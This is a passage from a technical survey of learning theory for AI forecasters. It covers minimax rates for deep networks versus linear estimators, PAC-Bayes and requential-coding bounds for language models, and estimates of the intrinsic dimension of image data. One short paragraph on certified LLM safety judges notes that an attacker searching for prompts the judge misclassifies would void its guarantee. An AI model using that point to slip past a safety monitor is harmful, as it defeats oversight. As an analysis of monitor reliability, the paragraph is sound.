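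| A few jumps, one variable | 2 | at least 4 (linear estimators) |
| Smoothness 2 along one unknown direction out of 100 | 2.4 | at least 3.9 (linear estimators) |
| Smooth regions with smooth boundaries, 100 variables, α = β = 2 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | more, by an unspecified amount (linear estimators) |

In the last row, the network is provably the best method but cannot learn the target in practice, so proving that a method is superior does not prove that it will succeed.

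The bounds for linear estimators in the third and fourth rows are also milder than they may sound. Suzuki and Nitanda use the term "curse of dimensionality" for a rate that approaches 1/√n as the number of inputs grows. Compared with a rate of 1/n, this means at most squaring the amount of data. If the network needs a thousand examples, the theorem is consistent with a linear estimator that needs a million. That difference would often decide which method an engineer uses, but it is much smaller than the exponential gap in the wavelet comparison.

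### Why linear estimators fall behind

Hayakawa and Suzuki traced these failures to a single limitation of linear estimators, which do no better on a class of functions than on the class's convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its members.

For two possible targets f and g, with the same inputs and noise, the estimator's error on their average is the average of its errors on f and g, because its prediction is linear in the labels. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the squared error on the average target is at most the larger of its squared errors on f and g. The same holds for weighted averages of any number of targets. Adding all these averages to the set of possible targets therefore leaves the estimator's worst-case error unchanged.

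This is a serious handicap when the convex hull is much larger than the class. A few numbers can describe a step function with one jump, but an average of many such steps, with jumps in different places, can approximate any curve whose total rise and fall is limited. A linear estimator that learned single steps quickly would have to learn all those curves equally quickly, and statisticians had already proved that no linear estimator can. The argument doesn't apply to a network, because its prediction depends nonlinearly on the labels and it can use them to locate the jump.

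The convex-hull argument distinguishes methods that adapt their features to the labels from methods that don't, rather than deep methods from shallow ones. Many methods other than deep networks also adapt to the labels. In the 1990s David Donoho and Iain Johnstone studied wavelet estimators that shrink small coefficients toward zero, and these also beat every linear estimator on some classes of functions. Decision trees use the labels to choose their splits. Imaizumi and Fukumizu say explicitly that they do not claim every method other than deep networks is suboptimal. SVMs, the main target of the 2007 argument, are not linear estimators either, because the weights they give to training examples depend nonlinearly on the labels. A kernel method is also not strictly a linear estimator if its user picks the kernel by comparing scores on held-out labels.

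### Whether training finds the good network

The four theorems describe the network that best fits the training data under the stated constraints, but engineers have no guarantee of finding it. Schmidt-Hieber's bound includes a term for the gap between the training loss reached and the lowest possible loss. When this gap is larger than the statistical rate, it determines the error. Suzuki and Nitanda note that computing their estimator would require a combinatorial search over which weights to set to zero.

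Early proofs that training succeeds applied to very wide networks with large initial weights. These networks cannot outperform kernel methods because they behave like kernel methods during training.

Suzuki and Akiyama (2020), in *Benefit of Deep Learning with Non-Convex Noisy Gradient Descent*, prove that a network trained by gradient descent can learn faster than any linear estimator. The targets are the outputs of an unknown two-layer "teacher" network whose units become steadily less important. A "student" network learns them by gradient descent with random noise added at each step, which helps it escape poor solutions. For one choice of settings with ten inputs, the student's error shrinks like n^(−0.75), where n is the number of examples, while no linear estimator can do better than about n^(−0.68). Suzuki and Akiyama call the algorithm tractable but acknowledge that its running time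 could be exponential in n at the noise level the theorem uses.

Akiyama and Suzuki (2022), in *Excess Risk of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks in Teacher-Student Settings*, removed the requirement of decreasing importance and added a second phase of ordinary gradient descent. With n examples and d inputs, the student's error shrinks like 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)) at best for linear estimators. But the student must have exactly as many units as the teacher, m, and the number of examples must exceed a quantity that grows exponentially with m²d. If we set the unspecified factors to 1, ten units and ten inputs would require more than 10⁴⁰⁰ examples. In the paper's experiment of that size, the test loss fell steadily in the second phase with only 1,000 examples. The condition is probably a limitation of the proof rather than the networks, so the theorem gives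 no useful estimate of how much data training needs.

Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues let the number of input variables grow along with the number of examples. As Suzuki and Akiyama summarize the 2019 result, the error of kernel methods stays above a fixed level however many examples there are. A 2020 follow-up found that kernel methods can also adapt when the data have low intrinsic dimension. The network's advantage therefore depends on the inputs as well as the target, and it is much smaller when the inputs already vary mainly in the directions that matter to the target.

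Barzilai's 2026 theorem on learned and fixed features removes one of these restrictions, since it holds for every input distribution, whereas Akiyama and Suzuki needed inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Simon and colleagues' comparison of linearized and ordinary networks may be more useful to a forecaster, because it checks predicted errors against measured ones. Its results support the same conclusion as the theorems.

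### Sparse compositionality

These results leave open whether real tasks belong to the favorable classes. *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) argues that every task a computer can perform efficiently does. A function is sparsely compositional if it is a composition of smaller functions that each take at most k inputs, where k does not grow with the total number of inputs. Every efficiently computable function has this structure, because any program that runs in polynomial time can be unrolled into a circuit of polynomial size whose gates each have only a few inputs.

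Poggio combines this with an approximation theorem. For a generic function of n variables with smoothness s, standard methods need about ε^(−n/s) parameters to reach an error of ε. With 1,000 variables, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ parameters. A deep network that mirrors the compositional structure needs a number proportional to ε^(−k/s), where each small function takes at most k variables. For k = 2, that is about 100 parameters per small function. Poggio thinks this explains why deep networks avoid the curse of dimensionality.

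The premise about circuits is standard computer science, but it proves less than it seems to, because the approximation theorem fixes the number of steps, whereas an unrolled program may need more steps as its input grows. Errors can also build up from step to step. Under Schmidt-Hieber's formula, a first step with smoothness 1 followed by ten steps with smoothness 1/2 has an effective smoothness of 1/1,024. Even with one variable per step, halving the error could then take about 2⁵¹³ times as much data.

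A more basic objection is that a function can be easy to compute but very hard to learn. Encryption is the standard example. A computer with the secret key can encrypt a message almost instantly, using a circuit of small gates. A few hundred pairs of messages and encrypted outputs usually contain enough information to determine a 256-bit key, so estimation error is not the obstacle. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible computation, including training a network, will find the key from those pairs.

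Poggio's learnability claim doesn't cover this case, because it requires training data that expose the small functions individually. Someone who could see the output of every gate in the encryption circuit would learn it easily. Poggio suggests that next-token prediction provides this kind of data, and much text, such as worked solutions and proofs, does include intermediate steps. Finding out how much of a given skill people have written down this way requires looking at the data, because the theorem doesn't cover it. Poggio also concedes that gradient descent often needs large, dense networks to find a sparse solution, so training may not benefit from the small parameter counts.

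The claim is also too general to favor one learner over another. Poggio argues that the theory covers every AI system because every AI system runs on a computer, but so do kernel machines and decision trees. Poggio makes one narrower prediction, that engineers should be able to remove most of the weights in a transformer's feedforward layers with little loss of accuracy, down to a level that depends on k rather than on the layer's width. Experiments can test this, but success would show that trained transformers are compressible, not that they will learn any particular task.

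### What the theorems can tell a forecaster

The theorems support the prediction that methods that learn their features from labels should need less data than methods with fixed features when the target has structure the designer did not anticipate. This has held for images, speech and text. A forecaster in 1993 who was undecided (b = 0.5) and gave Barron's premises a 30% chance of fitting (p = 0.3) would have moved to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 in favor of adjustable units, which was the right direction. The later theorems deserve less credit because they appeared after deep networks had already prevailed. They also have less room to change the forecast, since if b is already 0.95, even a theorem whose premises certainly fit can raise it by only five percentage points.

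These theorems compare deep networks with kernel methods, not one modern architecture with another. Transformers and convolutional networks both learn their features, so the convex-hull argument applies to neither. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem covers plain feedforward networks but not convolutional networks, recurrent networks, or residual networks, which add each layer's input to its output, as transformers do. Even if a theorist proved that two architectures both reach the minimax rate, their errors could still differ by a constant factor, which might be worth billions of dollars in computing costs.

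These bounds correctly identify the better method but are no guide to how many examples it needs before its advantage begins. For a function with a few jumps, Hayakawa and Suzuki's upper bound for networks is of order (log n)³/n and their lower bound for linear estimators is of order 1/√n. With both constants set to 1, the network's upper bound falls below the linear estimators' lower bound only above about 24 million examples (leaving aside samples of two or three). On a similar problem, Imaizumi and Fukumizu's small network was already ahead with 100 examples. Schmidt-Hieber suspects that logarithmic factors like these come from the method of proof.

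Forecasters also can't use the theorems to predict when AI will gain a capability. Suppose the amount of useful training data doubled every year and the target had smoothness 2. At the minimax rate, the error would halve every two years if the effective dimension were 4, but only every 26 years if it were 100. To choose between those forecasts, someone has to measure the effective dimension for the data and task in question.

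## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds, from small networks to language models

The theorems comparing deep networks with kernel methods cover every target function in some class and apply before any network is trained. PAC-Bayes and compression bounds apply to one trained network at a time, and they are tighter for networks with shorter descriptions. These bounds have given informative guarantees for networks with far more weights than training examples, and since 2023 theorists have extended them to language models.

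### The description-length bound

Wilson's reply to Zhang and colleagues used a bound of this kind, which has a short derivation. If someone fixes a rule before collecting the data, the probability that its true error exceeds its training error on n examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials.

To cover a rule chosen after seeing the data, agree in advance on a code that represents each possible rule h as a string of L(h) bits, with no string forming the beginning of another. For any such code, the numbers 2^(−L(h)) add up to at most 1. Now allow each rule a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L(h)). The total over all rules is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every rule at once, including whichever one the learner picks. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and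 solving for t gives

true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a network with an 8,000-bit description has a gap of at most about 24 percentage points. A network stored as 1.6 million 32-bit weights, about the size of the small Inception, takes 51.2 million bits, and the bound on its gap is a vacuous 1,900 percentage points or so. Even with zero training error, the guarantee is vacuous for any description longer than about 144,000 bits, so a network of this size would need a description averaging less than a tenth of a bit per weight to get an informative guarantee.

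The derivation doesn't use the number of weights or how the learner found the rule. An engineer can search for a short description after training, and can try several codes, as long as the description includes a few extra bits to identify which code was used.

### From single networks to distributions

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a probability distribution Q over networks instead of a single network. To make a prediction, one draws a network at random from Q. The theorist also fixes a prior distribution P before seeing the data. In the version that Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, take from earlier work, with probability at least 1 − δ,

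average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over the same draws. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q moves away from P. If Q puts all its weight on one network and P(h) is 2^(−L(h)), the divergence is L ln 2, and the formula becomes the description-length bound with a slightly larger logarithmic term.

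Using a distribution can save many bits, because networks often work about as well when their weights change a little. Suppose the prior for a weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training moves the weight to 0.5. If the network still works when that weight is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the weight adds 0.64 bits to the divergence, compared with 32 bits for storing it exactly.

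Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied this idea to networks with many more weights than training examples. One network, with 471,000 weights, was trained on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. After ordinary training, Dziugaite and Roy added random noise to the weights, then adjusted the weights and the amount of noise to minimize the bound. The divergence came to 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, which is roughly one bit for every 60 weights. With this divergence, the formula above would guarantee an error of at most about 24%, and a tighter version of the theorem gave 16.1%. The noisy network's measured error was 3.4%. For a network trained on random labels, the guarantee was vacuous.

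### From ImageNet to language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues compressed MobileNet, a small image classifier, by removing weights and storing the rest at low precision. They guaranteed that its top guess was wrong at most 96.5% of the time, while random guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time. The network's actual error was less than half the guaranteed maximum. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues trained networks along a small number of random directions and rounded the coordinates, which lowered the guaranteed maximum error to 93.5% on ImageNet and gave one of 58.2% on CIFAR-10.

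Lotfi and colleagues then turned to language models. Their first bound on the loss, for a model the size of GPT-2, was lower than the loss from uniform guessing but far higher than that of an ordinary GPT-2. They counted each document as one example because the words within a document are not independent. In a second paper, in 2024, they found a way to count tokens instead, which raises n for a standard web-text collection from about 8 million to about 9 billion.

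Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by taking account of how much the loss varies. Write C for the description length per training token, L ln 2/D, where D is the number of tokens. Leaving out a negligible term, the bound on the gap, in nats per token, is

C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and Σ depends on the variation in the loss. The bound applies to a slightly altered model that mixes a little uniform guessing into its predictions, because the loss could otherwise be infinite. In a bound like Hoeffding's, the whole range of the loss would multiply √C. Here the large factor ln V multiplies C, which is much smaller than √C when the description is short.

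Finzi and colleagues stored each weight in about 4 bits and trained at the standard ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so C is 4 × 0.693/20, or about 0.14, for a model of any size. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the guaranteed gap is at least 2 nats, which is large beside a typical loss of around 3. Finzi and colleagues found that the bound still improved with model size, because the loss varied less and rounding the weights did less damage. C itself would fall only if the model's description grew more slowly than its number of parameters.

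### How requential coding works

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues found such a description in *Requential Coding* (2026). They started from an older method, prequential coding, which describes a network by describing its training data. The sender and receiver begin with the same untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's predictions, so that likely text takes few bits. Both then train on that batch, and they repeat this with each new batch until the receiver has the same trained network as the sender.

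The calculation of the prequential code's length doesn't use the number of weights, but the length is the total area under the training-loss curve. Much of that area comes from unpredictable details of the text, which would take bits to encode even with a perfect predictor. For a network with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, Qiu and colleagues found that the prequential code was longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights.

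Requential coding avoids this cost by training the network on text that it generates itself. It involves two networks: a student, which is the one to describe, and a teacher, which trains on real data. In the standard setup they have the same architecture and starting weights. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, using a random-number generator whose seed the sender and receiver share.
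2. A selection rule compares the probabilities that the teacher and student give to each candidate and accepts one, so that accepted batches have the same distribution as the teacher's own output.
3. The sender records the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The receiver, who has the same student and the same seed, regenerates that candidate from its number. Both copies of the student then train on it.

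Suppose, for example, that there are only two possible batches, A and B. The student generates each half the time, while the teacher would generate A three-quarters of the time. The selection rule accepts every A and one-third of the Bs, so an accepted batch is A with probability 3/4, matching the teacher. Stating which batch was accepted would take 0.81 bits on average, but the divergence between teacher and student is only 0.19 bits. More efficient selection rules need about as many bits as the divergence, plus a small overhead per message that becomes negligible when a batch contains hundreds of thousands of tokens.

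The length of the description is therefore roughly the divergence between teacher and student, summed over all training steps. Adding weights lengthens it only if the student then diverges more from the teacher. Unpredictable data add little length, because a teacher trained on random strings learns almost nothing and so stays close to the student. The description-length bound applies because the receiver never needs the teacher and the real data affect the student only through the recorded numbers.

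The bound only requires that the code exist, so nobody has to send such a message. Finding an acceptable candidate takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the divergence. At an average of 0.05 bits per token, a batch of 524,288 tokens would require about 2^26,000 candidates. Qiu and colleagues instead drew batches directly from the teacher and added up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They also proved that an actual message would be close to the calculated length, and estimated the difference at less than 1% for a model with 100 million parameters.

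### How the guarantee changes with scale

Qiu and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and measured the description length, in bits, that each needed to match the smallest model's final loss. Larger models needed fewer bits. An ensemble of several networks also had a shorter description than a single network with the same loss. Qiu and colleagues point out that part of this advantage may come from the extra computation that larger models use during coding.

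With the data fixed at 2 billion characters of web text, the guaranteed loss also fell as models grew, from 1.51 nats per character at 1.7 million parameters to 1.38 at 247 million.

For models trained at 20 tokens per parameter, descriptions took around one bit per parameter, and this figure fell as a power law for the larger models. The next table gives the resulting guaranteed gap, using Finzi and colleagues' formula with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It leaves out Σ, so the true guarantees would be somewhat weaker.

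| Bits per parameter | C | Guaranteed gap, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.139 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.009 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |

Only the first two rows are close to results reported for models of this kind. If the power law continued, C would approach zero and the guaranteed gap would vanish. Finzi and colleagues earlier made a similar extrapolation, using a rough estimate of compressed size that didn't correspond to a working code. Qiu and colleagues have a valid code, but their power law is a fit to five models, the largest with about a billion parameters.

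The guarantee covers the student, which learned from the teacher's output, and not a model trained in the ordinary way. Developers often train models on the output of other models, which is called distillation, and they could in principle certify those models. They would have to distill any other model into a student first, and the guarantee would then apply only to the student.

### The prediction about repeated data

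Qiu and colleagues also trained a model for several passes through the same 100 million tokens. Training loss kept falling, but the description grew so quickly that the guarantee was strongest after about one pass and then weakened. They say this predicts that models gradually overfit when developers repeat data.

The direction of the prediction is right, since a model that sees the same text often enough will memorize some of it. The timing is less useful, because an upper limit on loss can rise while the loss itself falls. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training language models for up to four passes was nearly as good as using the same amount of fresh text. The requential code also exaggerates the problem because its length can only increase, even if the student later forgets what it learned early on, while the number of distinct training tokens stops increasing after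 the first pass. A forecaster who assumed that training should stop where the guarantee is best would expect a shortage of text to slow progress sooner than the experiments suggest.

### Guarantees for fine-tuned models

The description can be much shorter when a developer makes a small change to an existing model. If the original model was fixed before anyone collected the new data, the sender and receiver can share it as part of their code, and only the change counts toward L.

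Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this to study a common way of training models to reason, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. They first trained a teacher with many adjustable weights, then distilled it into a student made up of a frozen model with 4 billion parameters and only 3,984 adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five values. Storing a student's changes to the frozen model took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits.

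A language model's answers are random, and the usual derivation doesn't allow their probabilities to depend on the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore rewrote text generation as a fixed calculation applied to random numbers drawn beforehand. For mathematics, describing the student's change from the original model took 7,726 bits, and there were 456,285 training problems. The penalty for description length is about 9 percentage points, and testing the student on only a sample of the problems adds about 2 more. For writing database queries, with 2.5 million problems, the total penalty is about 6 points. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

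This is evidence against the pessimistic view that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model the answers to its training problems. The change for mathematics contained about one bit for every 59 problems, far too little to store their answers. The students also kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy, so most of what the teachers gained from training must have been simple enough to fit in a small file. But the result doesn't rule out memorization by the original model. If some of the problems were in its pretraining data, the code wasn't independent of the sample, and the guarantee doesn't strictly hold.

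*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applied the same approach to judges, which are models that classify other models' responses as safe or unsafe. The smallest change to a judge with 8 billion parameters used one adjustable number for each of its 32 layers and took 80 bits to describe (2 bits per number, plus 16 for a common scale). On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labeled examples, changes of this type guaranteed error rates of at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on which of five judges was used. Standard fine-tuning had an error rate 2 to 7 points lower, but its changes took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to describe and its guarantees were vacuous.

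The size of the judge mattered less than the size of the change, as expected when the original model adds nothing to the description length. The guarantee holds only if the monitored model, its instructions and the mix of user requests stay the same after certification. An attacker looking for prompts that the judge misclassifies would break that condition.

Lamb and colleagues stress that their method needs no held-out data, an advantage when labeled examples are scarce. That advantage may be smaller than it appears. Their smallest dataset had 792 examples, and at that size the description-length bound gives an 80-bit change a penalty of about 19 percentage points. Setting aside a fifth of the examples as a test set would give a margin of about 10 points for a judge of any complexity. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter bound than the description-length bound, but tighter bounds exist for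 test sets too.

The choice of prior can matter as much as the length of the change. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for prompts that make a language model detect hate speech. They used a language model's probabilities as the prior, so a natural-sounding prompt counted as simple. With about 160 examples, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a guaranteed error of at most 46.8% and a measured error of 11.2%. A long prompt optimized only for accuracy had a measured error of 14.1%, but its guarantee was vacuous.

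### Networks that nobody has compressed

Most of these guarantees apply to a modified network, but Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain proposed a way to transfer them to the original. A network can be wrong only where a simpler surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the surrogate's error plus how often they disagree, which one can estimate from unlabeled examples.

Bazinet and colleagues tried this on a ResNet with a CIFAR-10 test error of 5.8%. A compressed surrogate guaranteed an error of at most 35.1%, and a PAC-Bayes surrogate lowered that bound to 28.1%. The best bound, 17.4%, came from training a surrogate on a random subset of the data and testing it on the rest, which is an ordinary held-out test with one added step. The compressed surrogate also depended on held-out data. It had already been trained on half of the images, without counting that training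 toward its description length, and the training that was counted improved it only slightly, if at all. A bound computed from the size of the ResNet's weights was vacuous, at 3.8 × 10²¹ percent.

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report much tighter guarantees, including an error of at most 30% for a large image transformer with a validation error of 20%. They divide the input space into regions and add a penalty to the training error. In the version they compute, the penalty depends on how many examples fall in each region but not on the labels or the network, so it would be the same for a network that had memorized random labels. Inception V3 had a training error of 4.8% on random ImageNet labels. A penalty of 30 points or less would therefore guarantee an error below 35%, but the true error had to be 99.9%. The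 theorem cannot hold as stated for networks trained on the same data used to compute the bound. When Bazinet and colleagues computed the bound on separate data, it was 87% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10, close to the error rate of random guessing.

### Choosing the better of two networks

Even a loose bound would be useful if it were lower for the network that generalizes better. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures, some from bounds and some from experiments, on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They systematically varied common training settings and checked whether each measure rose and fell with the generalization gap. Some measures based on PAC-Bayes tracked the gap fairly well, but several based on the size of the weights tended to be lower for the network that generalized worse.

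Those scores were averages, which can hide consistent failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 of the measures under each kind of change separately, using 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one set of conditions. On SVHN alone, several were quite reliable in 90% of the conditions, so a measure that works on one dataset may not work on another. *Position* (2025) argues that many measures are also fragile, because small changes to training can alter them greatly while hardly affecting the network.

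*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect such failures. It proves that no bound computed only from the training set and the learned network can be tight for every data source when the network is large enough to fit almost anything. Two sources can produce the same training set but differ on new cases, with the same network doing well on one and badly on the other. The bound is the same for both, so if it holds for the second it must be loose for the first. A tight bound therefore needs an assumption about the data, which in PAC-Bayes enters through the prior.

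### Use in a forecast

These bounds come too late for most forecasts because calculating them requires a trained network. By then, a held-out test usually gives a more precise figure, as the CIFAR-10 and safety-judge examples show.

These bounds also don't predict how low the training loss will go, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know. A network that never changes from its starting weights takes zero bits to describe, so the bound allows almost no gap between its training and test loss, but its predictions are useless. Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024) argues more generally that such guarantees are relative to a class of rules chosen in advance, which may contain no accurate rule.

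The prediction that the gap will vanish is the closest this literature comes to a strategic forecast. It depends on the power law in description length continuing and on developers having enough fresh text to keep to 20 tokens per parameter. Qiu and colleagues argue that without this trend, scaling could have hit a gap that more training would not remove. That seems too strong for models trained for about one pass over their data, because their training loss already measures their loss on new text and has kept falling as models have grown. Forecasters had good reason to expect small gaps before anyone could prove them. In the terms used earlier, b was already close to 1, so a theorem with q = 1 could hardly change the forecast.

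The results on reinforcement learning are more informative, because there was doubt about whether the gains would carry over to new problems. They support a forecast that a model trained on many checkable problems will do better on others from the same source. Zhu and colleagues needed labeled examples of a different kind of problem to obtain guarantees for it. The description length then dropped out of the formula, leaving an ordinary test-set bound. After training on database queries, the model's guaranteed accuracy in mathematics was 4 points below what the original model had already achieved. A forecaster cannot calculate either kind of guarantee for a job that nobody has yet turned into checkable examples.

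## Whether real data lie near low-dimensional surfaces

In the worst case, the amount of data a learner needs grows exponentially with the number of input variables, yet neural networks learn from photographs that contain more than 100,000 numbers each. The usual explanation is the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real data lie on or near a smooth surface, or manifold, of low intrinsic dimension, meaning that the data vary in only a few independent directions. For example, if photographs of a chair differ only in the camera's angle around it and the brightness of the light, those two numbers determine every pixel. The photographs then lie on a two-dimensional surface in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) described a consensus that low dimension is "the only reason any methods work in very high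 dimensions".

### Stating the hypothesis precisely

The hypothesis that data lie near a low-dimensional surface cannot be false unless the surface is restricted in more than dimension, because some one-dimensional curve passes through every point of any finite dataset. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013) therefore limit the surface's volume and reach as well as its dimension d. Its volume must be at most V, so it cannot wind through the whole space. Its reach must be at least τ, meaning that every point closer than τ to the surface has a single nearest point on it. This rules out sharp bends and places where distant parts of the surface nearly touch. A circle's reach, for example, is its radius. The data count as near the surface if their mean squared distance from it is at most a chosen ε.

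If the data lie on such a surface and the target is smooth along it, the minimax rate depends on the surface's dimension, d, rather than on the number of pixels. For a target with smoothness 2, halving the error takes 2^((4+d)/4) times as much data, which is a factor of 8 when d is 8 and about 3,400 when d is 43. If d were 150,528, the number of values in a standard ImageNet photograph, the factor would have more than 11,000 digits.

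Kernel methods also benefit when data lie near a low-dimensional surface, as Bengio and LeCun acknowledged in 2007. The hypothesis could therefore explain why learning from photographs is possible at all, but not why deep networks do it better than competing methods.

### Estimating dimension from neighboring points

Most measurements start from the distances between neighboring data points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simplest estimator, TwoNN. For each point, TwoNN computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbor and r₂ is the distance to the second nearest.

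Suppose the data are evenly spread around the point. The nearest neighbor is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. In d dimensions, a ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the chance that the nearest neighbor lies within r₂/x is (1/x)^d. Therefore

P(μ > x) = x^(−d),

however densely the points are packed. Given N ratios, the most likely value of d is

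d = N / (ln μ₁ + … + ln μ_N).

If five points have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0, the logarithms add up to 1.70 and the estimate is 5/1.70, or about 2.9. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives the shortcut of dividing ln 2 by the logarithm of the median ratio, which yields 2.6 here.

Facco and colleagues instead discard the largest 10% of the ratios and fit a straight line to the rest. Without discarding any ratios, they got an estimate of 14.09 for 2,500 points from a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. Levina and Bickel's older maximum-likelihood estimator uses k neighbors rather than two. A larger k makes the estimate steadier but requires the data to be evenly spread over a larger region.

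That requirement causes trouble in high dimensions, where even the nearest neighbors are far away. Imagine 10,000 points spread evenly through a cube, and a smaller cube just large enough to contain one of them on average. In two dimensions, the smaller cube is 1% as wide as the large one. In 100 dimensions it is 91% as wide, so a point's neighborhood spans nearly the full width of the dataset. Levina and Bickel found that every method they compared underestimated high dimensions. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) showed that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

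Noise, by contrast, raises the estimate. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a flat sheet and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension, 2. Larger samples gave higher estimates, because neighbors were then close enough for the noise to matter. Facco and colleagues recommend looking for a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant. For the handwritten 2s in MNIST, they found such a range at 300 to 500 images, where the estimated dimension was 13.4.

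### The measured dimension of image collections

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to seven image collections. Their estimates of intrinsic dimension were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on whether they used 3, 5, 10 or 20 neighbors.

They checked the estimator on pictures generated by BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture. If all but a few of those numbers are fixed at zero, the dimension of the resulting pictures cannot exceed the number left free. The table gives estimates from 10,000 generated pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog.

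| Numbers left free | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate with 3 neighbors | 1.1 | 2.6 | 6.1 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Estimate with 10 neighbors | 2.0 | 5.0 | 11.1 | 18.2 | 27.1 | 32.1 | 31.7 |

The estimates are roughly right up to 16 dimensions, although three of those using ten neighbors exceed the maximum possible value. From 64 onward, the estimates do not distinguish one dimension from another. A ceiling in the estimator is a more likely explanation than basenji pictures really varying in only about 30 ways, because in another of the paper's experiments, Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 in 2,560 independent directions and got estimates of only 136 to 197. The ceiling is probably higher for ImageNet, which has far more images than the basenji test, but it is still safer to read 43 as a minimum.

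The choice of estimator matters even more. Pope and colleagues also tried three other estimators on CIFAR-10. The last column of the next table applies the minimax rate for smoothness 2 to each result.

| Estimator | Dimension of CIFAR-10 | Times more data to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Distances along a graph of neighbors | 7 | 7 |
| TwoNN | 11 | 13 |
| Maximum likelihood, 5 neighbors | 21 | 76 |
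| GeoMLE, which tries to correct for curvature and uneven density | 96 | 34 million |

Pope and colleagues had a good reason to prefer maximum likelihood, since the other three estimators did badly on BigGAN pictures with ten free numbers. They also objected that TwoNN gave MNIST a higher dimension than CIFAR-100, contrary to intuition, but this reason is weaker because the measurements were supposed to test such intuitions.

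Their experiments on learning are more persuasive. They trained a ResNet to distinguish generated basenjis from generated beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's inputs free to vary. The network needed more examples to reach a given test error as the dimension rose. When they held the dimension at 128 and varied the image width from 16 to 256 pixels, the number of examples needed hardly changed. This second test was undemanding, because resizing an image mostly adds or removes redundant pixels.

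The pattern was less consistent on real images. Pope and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Datasets with higher estimated dimension generally needed more training examples, but some of the curves crossed when data were scarce, and the curves for SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their dimensions implied. The results support ranking tasks by difficulty according to dimension, which is a much weaker claim than the exponential relationship in the theorems.

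### One surface or several

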